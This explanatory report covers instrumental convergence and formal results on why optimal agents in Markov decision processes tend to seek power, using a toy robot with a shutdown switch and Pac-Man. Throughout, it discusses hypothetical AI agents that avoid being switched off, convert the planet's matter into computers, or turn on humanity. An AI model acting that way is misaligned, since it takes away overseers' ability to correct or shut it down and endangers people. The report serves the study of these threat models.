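# How the structure of an environment makes power-seeking optimal

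## The instrumental convergence claim and the models used to test it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for a wide range of goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. For example, people with very different plans for their lives mostly agree that more money would help. The claim matters in the study of artificial intelligence because, if it is true, it allows some predictions about a system whose final goals nobody knows.

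In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so being switched off is very bad by its own standard, and it will act to keep people away from the switch. Extra space, time, energy and matter would help it play, and its goal gives no weight to whoever has them now.

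Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, and lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Bostrom drops the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

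A standard example is a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine has no ill will and no interest in power for its own sake. But a proof takes computation, and the planet's matter could be made into computers, so the plan with the best chance of success might be to convert the whole planet, including the people on it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) credits the example to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, though the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* gives that origin only as a possibility. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but any other hard problem can replace it in the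 example.

The machine's plan to turn matter into computers depends much more on its surroundings than on its particular goal. It would choose the same plan if its goal were to calculate the digits of pi instead of proving the Riemann hypothesis. But the plan works only if there is matter within reach, the machine has the technology to turn it into computers, more computing improves the odds of a proof, and nobody else can stop it. If the same machine were in a room from which none of its actions could reach the outside, it would have no plan of that kind to choose.

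Bostrom's wording allows for this, since it covers situations as well as final goals. This report is about the situations, specifically which features of an environment give agents with different goals a reason to pursue the same means, and which remove that reason.

Bostrom and Omohundro both give cases in which the value of an instrumental goal depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain. An agent that can't easily gather resources may do better to leave them where they are, and a late starter may have nothing left to colonise if its rivals already hold everything within reach. Omohundro describes an exception to goal preservation in which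 an agent faces an opponent who can inspect its goals. The agent may gain by adding a desire for retribution, because the opponent will then be more reluctant to harm it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) applies the argument for acquiring resources to a chess player only if "having more resources helps you play better chess", which depends on the player's environment as much as on chess.

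Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would change its behavior at once while keeping the same goal.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Bostrom's thesis consists of two claims, the first "implying" the second, and the argument that AI systems might disempower humanity needs a third. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the three claims and argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish the third.

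The weakest claim is that having certain means would raise the chance of success for many goals in many situations. This is hard to deny. Turner and colleagues give the example of Atari games, where staying alive helps an agent whether its objective is to finish the game or to satisfy its curiosity.

The claim that many intelligent agents would pursue those means goes beyond the claim that the means would be useful to them. An agent can have a use for something and still not pursue it, because it usually cares about more than one thing. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would serve many of his goals. He wouldn't necessarily rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

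The strongest claim is that many agents would pursue such means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. This claim is about how far agents would go, not only what they would seek. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but few people rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to the poor odds and partly to most people finding the prospect unappealing.

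Bostrom does argue that even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but as long as no other action has higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquiring the means to check. The argument depends heavily on an environment where acquiring more resources has no relevant drawback. If it takes a lot of effort or puts the 32 paperclips at risk, the agent has a reason to stop.

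Formal models of optimal agents assume that an agent pursues whatever is most useful for its goal. The function that represents the goal covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, and the agent does whatever scores best overall. Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank would appear as a low score for outcomes in which he has robbed one. The assumption gives no reason to expect that real systems are optimal, or that their goals resemble most of the goals a theorist chooses to count. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to connect optimal behaviour with the behaviour of trained systems.

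### The vocabulary of decision processes

A very small world can illustrate the terms. The agent is a robot standing in a hall. A switch on the wall turns the robot off permanently, and a door next to the switch leads to a workshop. In the workshop, the robot can stay where it is or go through a gate into a garden, and the gate locks behind it.

This world has four states: hall, off, workshop and garden. A state describes everything the model represents about the world at one moment. An action is a choice open to the agent in a state, such as pressing the switch or opening the door. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the rules by which actions change states. It does not include the agent's goal. In the robot's world, the result of each action in a given state is fixed, but in other environments the rules may give only the probability of each result.

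A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state, which the agent receives for every step it spends there. In this example, the reward is 0 in the hall, 3 when the robot is off, 1 in the workshop and 4 in the garden. The environment and the reward function together form a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot's options in the workshop therefore do not depend on how it got there.

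A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each state, for example "in the hall, open the door; in the workshop, go through the gate". It is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

Comparing how much reward policies earn requires a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual method is to multiply reward by a discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . An agent with γ near 0 cares almost only about the present, and it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1. The alternative is to use the average reward per step over an unlimited future.

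| What the robot does from the hall | Total, discount rate 0.5 | Total, discount rate 0.9 | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presses the switch | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Enters the workshop and stays | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Goes through the workshop to the garden | 2.5 | 33.3 | 4 |

At a discount rate of 0.5, the robot turns itself off because the garden's higher reward doesn't make up for starting one step later. When the rate is above two-thirds, it heads for the garden. The garden also gives the higher average reward, which depends only on where the robot ends up and not on the step spent crossing the workshop.

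A terminal state is one the agent cannot leave. Theorists often use terminal states to represent shutdown or death, but a locked garden that a robot cannot leave is also a terminal state, even though the robot is still running.

A utility function is a more general way to represent a goal. Omohundro takes the notion from economics, where it gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent ranks its options by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. An outcome can be a whole history, so a utility function can express goals that rewards attached to single states cannot. For example, a robot might most prefer to spend exactly three steps in the workshop and then go to the garden. No assignment of rewards to the four states makes that the uniquely best plan, because if leaving is strictly better than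 staying after three steps, it was already better after one.

Omohundro argues that an advanced agent will have a utility function because an agent without one is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. An agent able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such faults. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same assumption because it is standard in the field, but he doubts the arguments that optimisation must produce such agents.

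### Fixing the environment and varying the goal

If we swap two of the robot's rewards, so that being off is worth 4 and the garden 3, the robot presses the switch however far-sighted it is. The hall, the door and the gate haven't changed, so this environment doesn't make staying on optimal for every goal, and a claim of instrumental convergence has to be about what happens across many goals. The natural way to study such a claim is to keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function over all the possibilities, and see which actions are optimal more often.

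Starting from the environment rather than the goal also has practical advantages. Turner and colleagues observe that a developer may know where a system will operate without knowing exactly what reward it will end up optimising, and that anyone reasoning about future systems knows even less about their goals. The method also bears on an old dispute between researchers who expect intelligent agents to seek power and others who suspect that this expectation projects human instincts onto machines. If an action is optimal for most goals in a set that was not based on human psychology, the explanation has to lie in the environment.

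Tarsney treats a randomly generated goal as representing ignorance about what an agent wants. On this view, every way of assigning the same set of utilities to outcomes should be equally likely, so a robot is as likely to assign 4 to the garden and 3 to being off as the reverse. No goal can be ruled out beforehand, either. These conditions are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, but developers choose training objectives on purpose, and the goals of actual systems may be nothing like a random draw.

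Tarsney also objects that the existing theorems rest on substantial assumptions about the environment, and so give only limited support to a thesis about "a wide range of situations". This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites a theorem about one kind of world as proof of Bostrom's general claim. But the assumptions are the interesting part of the theorems for studying what an environment contributes, because each is a condition that only some environments meet.

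Five features come up repeatedly, and the robot's world has three of them. First, the switch is an irreversible fork, a choice the agent cannot undo. Second, there is a symmetry between sets of options. Remaining off forever has the same shape as remaining in the workshop forever, with one label changed, so the door offers a relabelled copy of what the switch offers, plus the garden. Third, the two choices lead to disjoint sets of outcomes, because no state the robot can reach after pressing the switch is one it can reach after opening the door. If a caretaker turned the robot back on every morning, the sets would overlap, and the robot would lose only one night by pressing the switch.

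The other two features require a world in which actions use up resources and someone else may have a stake. The first is that taking some resources yields more than it uses up. Bostrom's example is a space probe that builds copies of itself, so that one launch could in time bring in the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model divides the world into separate regions, work out when taking such resources is worthwhile. The second feature is barriers between domains, which determine whether an agent's actions in one part of the world can change another part or draw resources from it. A wall is one kind of barrier. An owner who can defend a territory can also be a barrier, if the agent would use up more in taking the territory than it would gain.

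## Power as the ability to reach many goals

To find out whether an environment makes power-seeking optimal, we need a measure of how much power an agent has in each state. Turner and colleagues start from what philosophers call the dispositional view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Someone who is tied up has little power in this sense, whatever they want, because they can pursue few goals. Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

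### An agent's options

A state visit distribution records how much time an agent will spend in each state if it starts from a given state and follows a given policy. A visit after t steps is weighted by γᵗ, just as a reward would be. For example, suppose the robot in the hall has a discount rate of 0.5. If it presses the switch, its one step in the hall has a weight of 1, and its later steps, all spent switched off, have a combined weight of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.

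| What the robot does from the hall | Hall | Off | Workshop | Garden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presses the switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters the workshop and stays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes through the workshop to the garden | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here. To get the total reward for a row, we multiply each weight by the reward for that state and add the results. With a reward of 1 in the workshop and 4 in the garden, the last row gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, as before.

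Visit distributions count as the agent's options because they contain everything about a policy that can affect its reward and don't depend on the goal. Two policies with the same visit distribution earn the same reward under every reward function. For example, a robot that presses the switch never reaches the workshop, so what its policy would have done there doesn't affect its reward. When the environment involves chance, the distribution gives expected visits.

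Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if, for at least one reward function and discount rate, it earns strictly more than every other option from the same state. All other options are dominated. Suppose the garden gate did not lock, so that the robot could walk back and forth between the workshop and the garden. Walking back and forth forever is then a dominated option, because the robot would earn more by staying in whichever place has the higher reward, and would earn the same by staying in either if the rewards were equal. For any reward function, at least one of the best options is non-dominated, so an agent can ignore the dominated ones without losing any reward.

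Whether an option is dominated depends on what else the agent can do. If the robot could visit the garden but had to leave after one step, walking back and forth would be the only way to collect the garden's reward repeatedly, and it would be the best plan for some reward functions.

### From one goal to the average over goals

For a single reward function R, the optimal value V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from the best option available in state s. It measures how well an agent starting from s can do at one goal. Its average over a distribution of reward functions measures how well the agent can do at goals in general. The agent picks its best option separately for each reward function, so having more options can raise the average.

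This average has two faults as a measure of control. It includes the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent receives whatever it does. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues therefore subtract R(s), which leaves weights that add up to γ/(1 − γ), and then multiply by (1 − γ)/γ so that they add up to 1:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

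The result is on the same scale as the reward for a single step. When γ is 0 or 1, POWER is the limit of the formula as γ approaches that value.

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states in a small environment, which are a terminal state, a left-hand state and a right-hand state. From the right-hand state, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. From the left-hand state, it can also stay put or move to a neighbour, but it must return on the next step. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

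An agent in the terminal state always gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent in the right-hand state can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, and the higher of two such rewards is 2/3 on average. (The probability that both are below x is x², which gives the higher one a mean of 2/3.) The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so POWER gets closer to 1 as the agent gains more states to settle in.

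From the left-hand state, the agent can move to the better of two states, which is worth 2/3 on average. Whichever it chooses, it then returns to the left-hand state, which is worth 1/2 on average. These two steps repeat, so POWER is a weighted average of 2/3 and 1/2, namely (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ near 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
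| Left-hand | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Right-hand | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the agent cares only about the next step, the left-hand state is as good as the right-hand one. POWER can also rise with the discount rate. With random rewards, the robot in the hall has a POWER of about 2/3 when γ is near 0, because its next step leads either to the workshop or to being off. When γ is near 1, its POWER is about 3/4, because it can choose among three places to end up. Alexander Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives an everyday example. If one flatmate picks today's ice cream shop and the other picks where they will both live next year, the first gains short-term POWER and the second gains long-term POWER.

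One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Opening the door seeks more POWER than pressing the switch, because the workshop has a POWER of 2/3 and the off state has 1/2. This definition compares actions at a single step, so a robot may seek POWER at one step and give it up at the next. If it goes on from the workshop to the locked garden, its POWER drops to 1/2, the same as if it had been turned off.

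POWER assumes that the agent can find the best option for every goal, which is sometimes unrealistic. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has five terminal states, two of which are almost impossible to find because only one action out of an astronomical number leads to each. With uniform random rewards and γ at 1, the agent's POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. An agent can therefore gain this kind of power by learning, even while it stays in the same state.

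### What reversible moves do to POWER

POWER can't exceed the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay there. With random rewards, the maximum in the robot's four-state world is 4/5. The hall's POWER is lower because the robot can't stay there.

If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and carry on from there, losing at most one step's worth of reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. For states k steps apart, repeating the argument gives a limit of (c − b)(1 − γᵏ), which is about 0.1 for ten steps in this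 example.

A far-sighted agent that can quickly undo every move therefore has almost the same POWER wherever it is, and none of its actions can change its POWER much. Large differences in POWER for a far-sighted agent require moves that are impossible or very slow to undo. When the garden gate is locked, the robot's POWER is 2/3 in the workshop and 1/2 in the garden. Unlocking the gate raises its POWER in the garden to 2/3, so the lock accounts for the whole difference. With the gate unlocked, the robot can still strongly prefer one place to the other, but only because of its particular rewards.

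### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of an agent's control that doesn't involve goals. It is the most information that the agent's actions could transmit, where the actions are the signals sent and the state of the world n steps later is the message received. If nothing in the environment is random, this is the logarithm of the number of observably different states that the agent can reach in n steps.

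Empowerment uses the maximum information an agent's actions can transmit, because the amount transmitted when the agent acts at random can understate its choices. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks uniformly, its actions transmit only about 0.05 nats (a unit of information). If it picks the odd one out half the time, they transmit 0.69 nats, the logarithm of 2, which is the correct value for two distinct choices.

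Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n, and they describe an environment in which the answer depends on whether n is even or odd. They also describe two environments that have equal empowerment for every n, even though the agent has more control in one of them. In that environment, it can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. In the other, reaching the intermediate state it wants may prevent it from reaching the later one it wants. POWER is higher where the choices are independent, at least for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole sequences of states might handle these cases, and Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says only that POWER "seems better".

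*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of empowerment based on sequences and finds a different problem. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals, and a robot decides which controls respond to the person. The robot can make the goals reachable, or it can block them all and give the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. Over three steps, flipping one switch or none at each step, the person can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences, which is 9 bits of empowerment. When the goals are reachable, the person can produce only 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits, but can attain any goal with certainty. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block the goals and provide the switches.

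Averaging over goals doesn't by itself solve this problem. The board has 2⁷ = 128 configurations, and if each is a state with its own random reward, the board also gives a far-sighted person more POWER. It is useless only because none of the four goals depends on it, so whether it adds power depends on which goals are counted. A result in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Heitzig and Potham, is consistent with this. The paper measures a person's power, in bits, from their chances of attaining each goal in a set. When every state counts as a goal and the person is fully rational, this measure is at least as high as empowerment.

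Empowerment and goal attainment can rank states differently even when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that increases with goal attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so roughly four out of five pairs of states were in the same order in both rankings.

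### Resources and power over other people

A resource adds to an agent's POWER only if the environment lets the agent turn it into options. Turner notes that money lets us do more because of where we are, and that it would be much less useful to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. In another of Turner's examples, a clown seeks POWER by stealing millions of dollars from organised crime, then loses that POWER by burning the money.

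In a review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth objects that this kind of model makes resources hard to discuss. A state in an MDP is a single object with no parts, so the model has no natural way to express that some part of the world is a resource or that two agents are competing for it. We can use POWER to compare how well placed an agent is in two states, but not to identify which feature of the world is responsible for the difference. This objection seems right, and it is a reason to also study models that divide the world into regions.

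POWER is defined for one agent, with everyone else included in the rules by which states change, so it doesn't measure power over other people. If someone unlocks the garden gate, the robot in the garden gains POWER without anyone needing to lose any. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies a person who takes advice from an AI system, and defines power differently for the person and the system. The person's power is how much they can guarantee themselves, for each thing they might want, whatever the system advises. The system's power is how far it can push the world away from the course it would take if the person acted alone, so the ability to wreck things counts fully towards it, even if wrecking them would serve hardly any goals.

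### Which goals go into the average

The values of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on drawing every state's reward in the same way. Suppose instead that the distribution contains only one reward function, which gives 1 for the terminal state and 0 for every other state. The terminal state then has a POWER of 1, the maximum. The right-hand state has a POWER of 0, because the agent can't reach the terminal state from there.

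Less extreme distributions can have a similar effect. If the robot's reward for being off is a random number between 0 and 2, while its other rewards are between 0 and 1, being off has a POWER of 1 and the workshop still has 2/3. This change in rewards gives the robot no more control when it is off.

Oberman criticises POWER because it requires a distribution over reward functions, which is what critics of the power-seeking theorems most often attack, and because it mixes an agent's ability to steer with its luck in having good outcomes within reach. Oberman instead compares the sets of futures that agents can bring about. If one agent's set includes everything in another's, the agent with the larger set can do at least as well at every goal, and the comparison doesn't need a distribution. Tarsney uses a similar definition, in which an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range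 of probability distributions over outcomes. POWER agrees with these comparisons whenever one set of futures includes the other.

However, inclusion leaves many pairs of states unranked. The robot has a choice in the workshop and none when it is off, but being off for ever is not one of the futures available from the workshop, so neither state's set of futures includes the other's. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which state has more POWER under most ways of reassigning the same rewards among the states.

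## Symmetry: when one choice contains a copy of another

In the robot's world, the door offers a relabelled copy of what the switch offers, plus the garden. Turner and colleagues prove that when one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another like this, the larger set is at least as good for most goals, provided the two sets meet certain conditions on how they fit into the rest of the environment.

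### Swaps, copies and orbits

A label swap exchanges the names of some pairs of states and leaves the other names alone. Doing it twice restores the original names, so mathematicians call it an involution. Exchanging "off" and "workshop" is a label swap, but renaming "off" as "workshop", "workshop" as "garden" and "garden" as "off" is not, because it takes three rounds to restore the original names.

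A set of options B contains a copy of a set A if a label swap turns every option in A into an option in B. Both the states and the timing of the visits have to match. A robot that is off has only one option, staying off for ever. Swapping "off" and "workshop" turns this into staying in the workshop for ever, which is one of the two options available from the workshop. The set of options from "off" doesn't contain a copy of the workshop's set, because a label swap can't turn two different options into the same one.

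We can relabel reward functions too. In the earlier example, the rewards were 0 in the hall, 3 for being off, 1 in the workshop and 4 in the garden. After the swap, being off is worth 1 and the workshop 3. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. Four different rewards can go to four states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so this orbit has 24 members. Orbits are smaller when rewards repeat, and a reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit.

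A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly favour the opposite. Members that favour neither side don't count. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because an even split is enough, but also stronger because the condition must hold in every orbit, whatever reward values are being reassigned.

Turner and colleagues state their results for probability distributions over reward functions, with a single reward function as a special case. Distributions have orbits too. If a distribution puts nearly all its probability on the robot valuing the garden most, its orbit includes one that puts the same probability on the robot valuing being off most. If a distribution treats all states alike, as the independent random rewards in the POWER examples do, relabelling the states doesn't change it. It is then the only member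 of its orbit, so any result that holds for most distributions in an orbit holds for it.

### Why the smaller set never wins a majority

Suppose B contains φA, the copy of A produced by the label swap φ. Write φR for the relabelled version of a reward function R, and best(A, R) for the highest total reward that any option in A earns under R. Relabelling the options and the rewards together leaves every total unchanged, so best(φA, φR) = best(A, R). Since B contains φA, the best option in B is at least as good as the best in φA under every reward function.

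Now take any R that favours the smaller set, so that best(A, R) > best(B, R). Then:

best(B, φR) ≥ best(φA, φR) = best(A, R) > best(B, R) ≥ best(φA, R) = best(A, φR)

The two ends of the chain show that φR favours B. The last step relabels φA and R together, which works because applying φ twice to A gives back A. This is why the definition of a copy requires a swap and not just any renaming.

So the swap turns every reward function that favours A into one that favours B. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because applying it twice gives back the original. Therefore, at least as many reward functions in the orbit favour B as favour A. The same argument works with averages over a distribution.

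With the rewards from the earlier example and a discount rate of 0.5, the robot presses the switch. If the rewards for being off and for the workshop are swapped, it opens the door. But a swap doesn't always turn opening the door into pressing the switch. If being off is worth 1, the workshop 0 and the garden 4, the robot opens the door both before and after the swap. Because of pairs like this, opening the door is optimal for more reward assignments than pressing the switch is.

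### States and actions at any discount rate

The first application is to POWER. In proposition 6.6, Turner and colleagues prove that if the options from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options from another, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate. If that state also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, there is at least one orbit in which the state with fewer options does not have at least as much POWER for most reward functions.

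The workshop and the off state meet both conditions. For a single reward function, the off state's POWER is the reward for being off, and the workshop's POWER is the higher of the workshop and garden rewards. The workshop therefore has more POWER for 16 of the 24 members of the orbit, and the off state has more for the other 8.

The result also applies to the left-hand and right-hand states from the previous section. The right-hand state offers every option the left-hand one does, under different labels, and also lets the agent stay in the neighboring state. Its POWER is higher for most reward functions, not only for the uniform random rewards used to calculate 0.67 and 0.61. But the result compares only two states at a time. For most reward functions, the terminal state's POWER is no higher than the left-hand state's, and for most, the left-hand state's is no higher than the right-hand state's.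 These two majorities may consist of different members of an orbit, so it doesn't follow that all three states are in that order for most reward functions.

Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or action a′, and the options that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. The proposition has two conclusions, each with its own condition on which states the agent can reach:

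- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most reward functions.
- If the states that lie beyond a and a′ can be reached from s only by taking one of those two actions (or an action with identical effects) in s, then a is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as a′ is.

Both conditions hold for the robot in the hall. It can't return after pressing the switch, and there is no other way to reach the off state, the workshop or the garden. So opening the door should never lose a majority, whatever the discount rate. Counting the 24 members of the orbit confirms this.

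| Discount rate | Opening the door is optimal | Pressing the switch is optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 8 |

A robot that cares only about the next step compares one state against one: being off and being in the workshop. As it becomes more far-sighted, it also gives weight to the garden.

The proposition needs the condition about returning because the options that begin with a′ all come from policies that take a′ every time the agent is in s. If a caretaker carried the robot back to the hall each morning and turned it on, those options would leave out the plan of pressing the switch today and opening the door tomorrow. The robot's POWER after pressing the switch accounts for that plan, so comparing the options that begin with each action would no longer show which action seeks more POWER.

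The other condition rules out a third action that leads to some of the same places. Suppose we remove the garden and add a trapdoor in the hall that drops the robot into the workshop or a cellar with equal probability. Wherever the robot ends up, it stays. The switch and the door each lead to one state, so each contains a copy of the other, and without the trapdoor neither would have an advantage. Now assign rewards of 1, 3 and 4 to being off, the workshop and the cellar in all six possible ways. Pressing the switch is best in three cases, the door in two and the trapdoor in one. A high reward in the workshop makes both the door and the trapdoor attractive, so the trapdoor competes more with the door than with the switch. Swapping the labels "off" and "workshop" changes where the trapdoor leads, so the symmetry argument no longer applies.

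Turner and colleagues suggest that the proposition explains why an agent crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase immediately. An agent that leaves it whole can do much the same things as one that has broken it, and can still break it later. Their tentative wording seems right, because the proposition applies only if the two sets of options match step by step. They describe the symmetries that work at every discount rate as hard to satisfy.

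### Average reward and final cycles

The robot's world shows why discounting makes copies hard to find. The robot can settle in the garden, just as it can in the workshop, but the garden doesn't provide a second copy of being off because the robot reaches it one step later. With a discount rate of 0.5 and the same rewards as before, the robot still presses the switch if we swap the rewards for the garden and for being off.

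If the agent maximises average reward, the delay doesn't matter, because the average depends only on the final cycle, the state or loop of states in which the agent remains for ever. From the hall, the agent can reach three final cycles: being off, staying in the workshop and staying in the garden. All three are now copies of one another. In environments that involve chance, a final cycle is the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state.

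For agents of this kind, the number and shape of the final cycles determine POWER. If one state's final cycles contain a copy of another state's non-dominated final cycles, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, no matter how long or indirect the routes to those cycles are.

Theorem 6.13 is the corresponding result about where agents end up. It applies to two sets of final cycles that the agent can reach from its current state, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. None of the agent's other non-dominated final cycles may share a state with either set. Under these conditions, for most reward functions, it is average-optimal to end up in the larger set rather than the smaller one. If the larger set also has a non-dominated final cycle outside the copy, the opposite claim is false.

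The other final cycles must share no states with the two sets, so that a swap between the sets leaves everything else the agent could do unchanged. The limit on third actions in proposition 6.9 serves the same purpose. The trapdoor violates the requirement on final cycles, because a robot that uses it has an even chance of ending up in the workshop. The count is still three to two in favour of the switch for average reward, so the theorem would be false without the requirement.

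Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up somewhere other than the first. The requirement about shared states holds automatically, because the larger set consists of all the remaining final cycles. If the agent can reach at least three such states, the opposite claim is false.

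### A test for forks in the road

Theorem 6.13 is about destinations, and an agent may have several ways to reach the same one. We can therefore draw a conclusion about the agent's current action only at a fork, where that action determines which destinations remain. Turner and colleagues give a practical test for this case. If two actions lead to disjoint sets of final cycles, and one set contains a copy of the other, then the action with the larger set tends to be average-optimal and to seek POWER. If the agent has further actions, the condition on shared states still applies. They expect such forks to be fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

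When the sets overlap, an optimal agent can be more likely to choose the state with less POWER. In a small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, the agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3. From the higher-POWER state, it can reach every non-dominated final cycle that it can reach from the lower-POWER state. Yet with independent uniform rewards and a discount rate approaching 1, moving to the lower-POWER state is optimal with a probability of 2/3. The example shows that optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition.

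Shutdown usually passes the test. If we represent it by a terminal state, an agent that has been shut down has exactly one final cycle, which is to remain in that state. Any other state in which the agent can stay for ever is a copy of it. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so if its best final cycle lies elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown completely. Most other places can be passed through. A robot could stand still for ever in the middle of a room, and corollary 6.14 implies that most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else, but that gives the robot no reason to avoid walking across the middle.

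Turner and colleagues illustrate the point with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches him. They keep the rules by which the game changes from one state to the next, but drop the usual score and consider all possible reward functions on the states. When Pac-Man dies, he enters a "game over" state that shows the final position of everything in the maze. Suppose a ghost is right next to him on the left. If he went left, he would end up in one particular "game over" state, and no other final cycle would be reachable. In the other directions there are thousands. For most reward functions, it is therefore average-optimal not to go left, even though most of them have nothing to do with collecting pellets. (Ghosts that move at random complicate the argument, as the next section explains.)

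Some of the thousands of other outcomes are also deaths, in different parts of the maze or with different pellets eaten. An agent that avoids the ghost on its left may prefer to die later, somewhere else. The result is about avoiding immediate death from that ghost, and the other directions have an advantage partly because the model treats each final screen as a separate state.

Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The qualification matters because the theorem compares actions available in the environment. The agent must therefore have an action that prevents the shutdown, and somewhere else to end up. If a robot's battery runs out at midnight whatever it does, it has no such action, and the symmetry argument doesn't apply.

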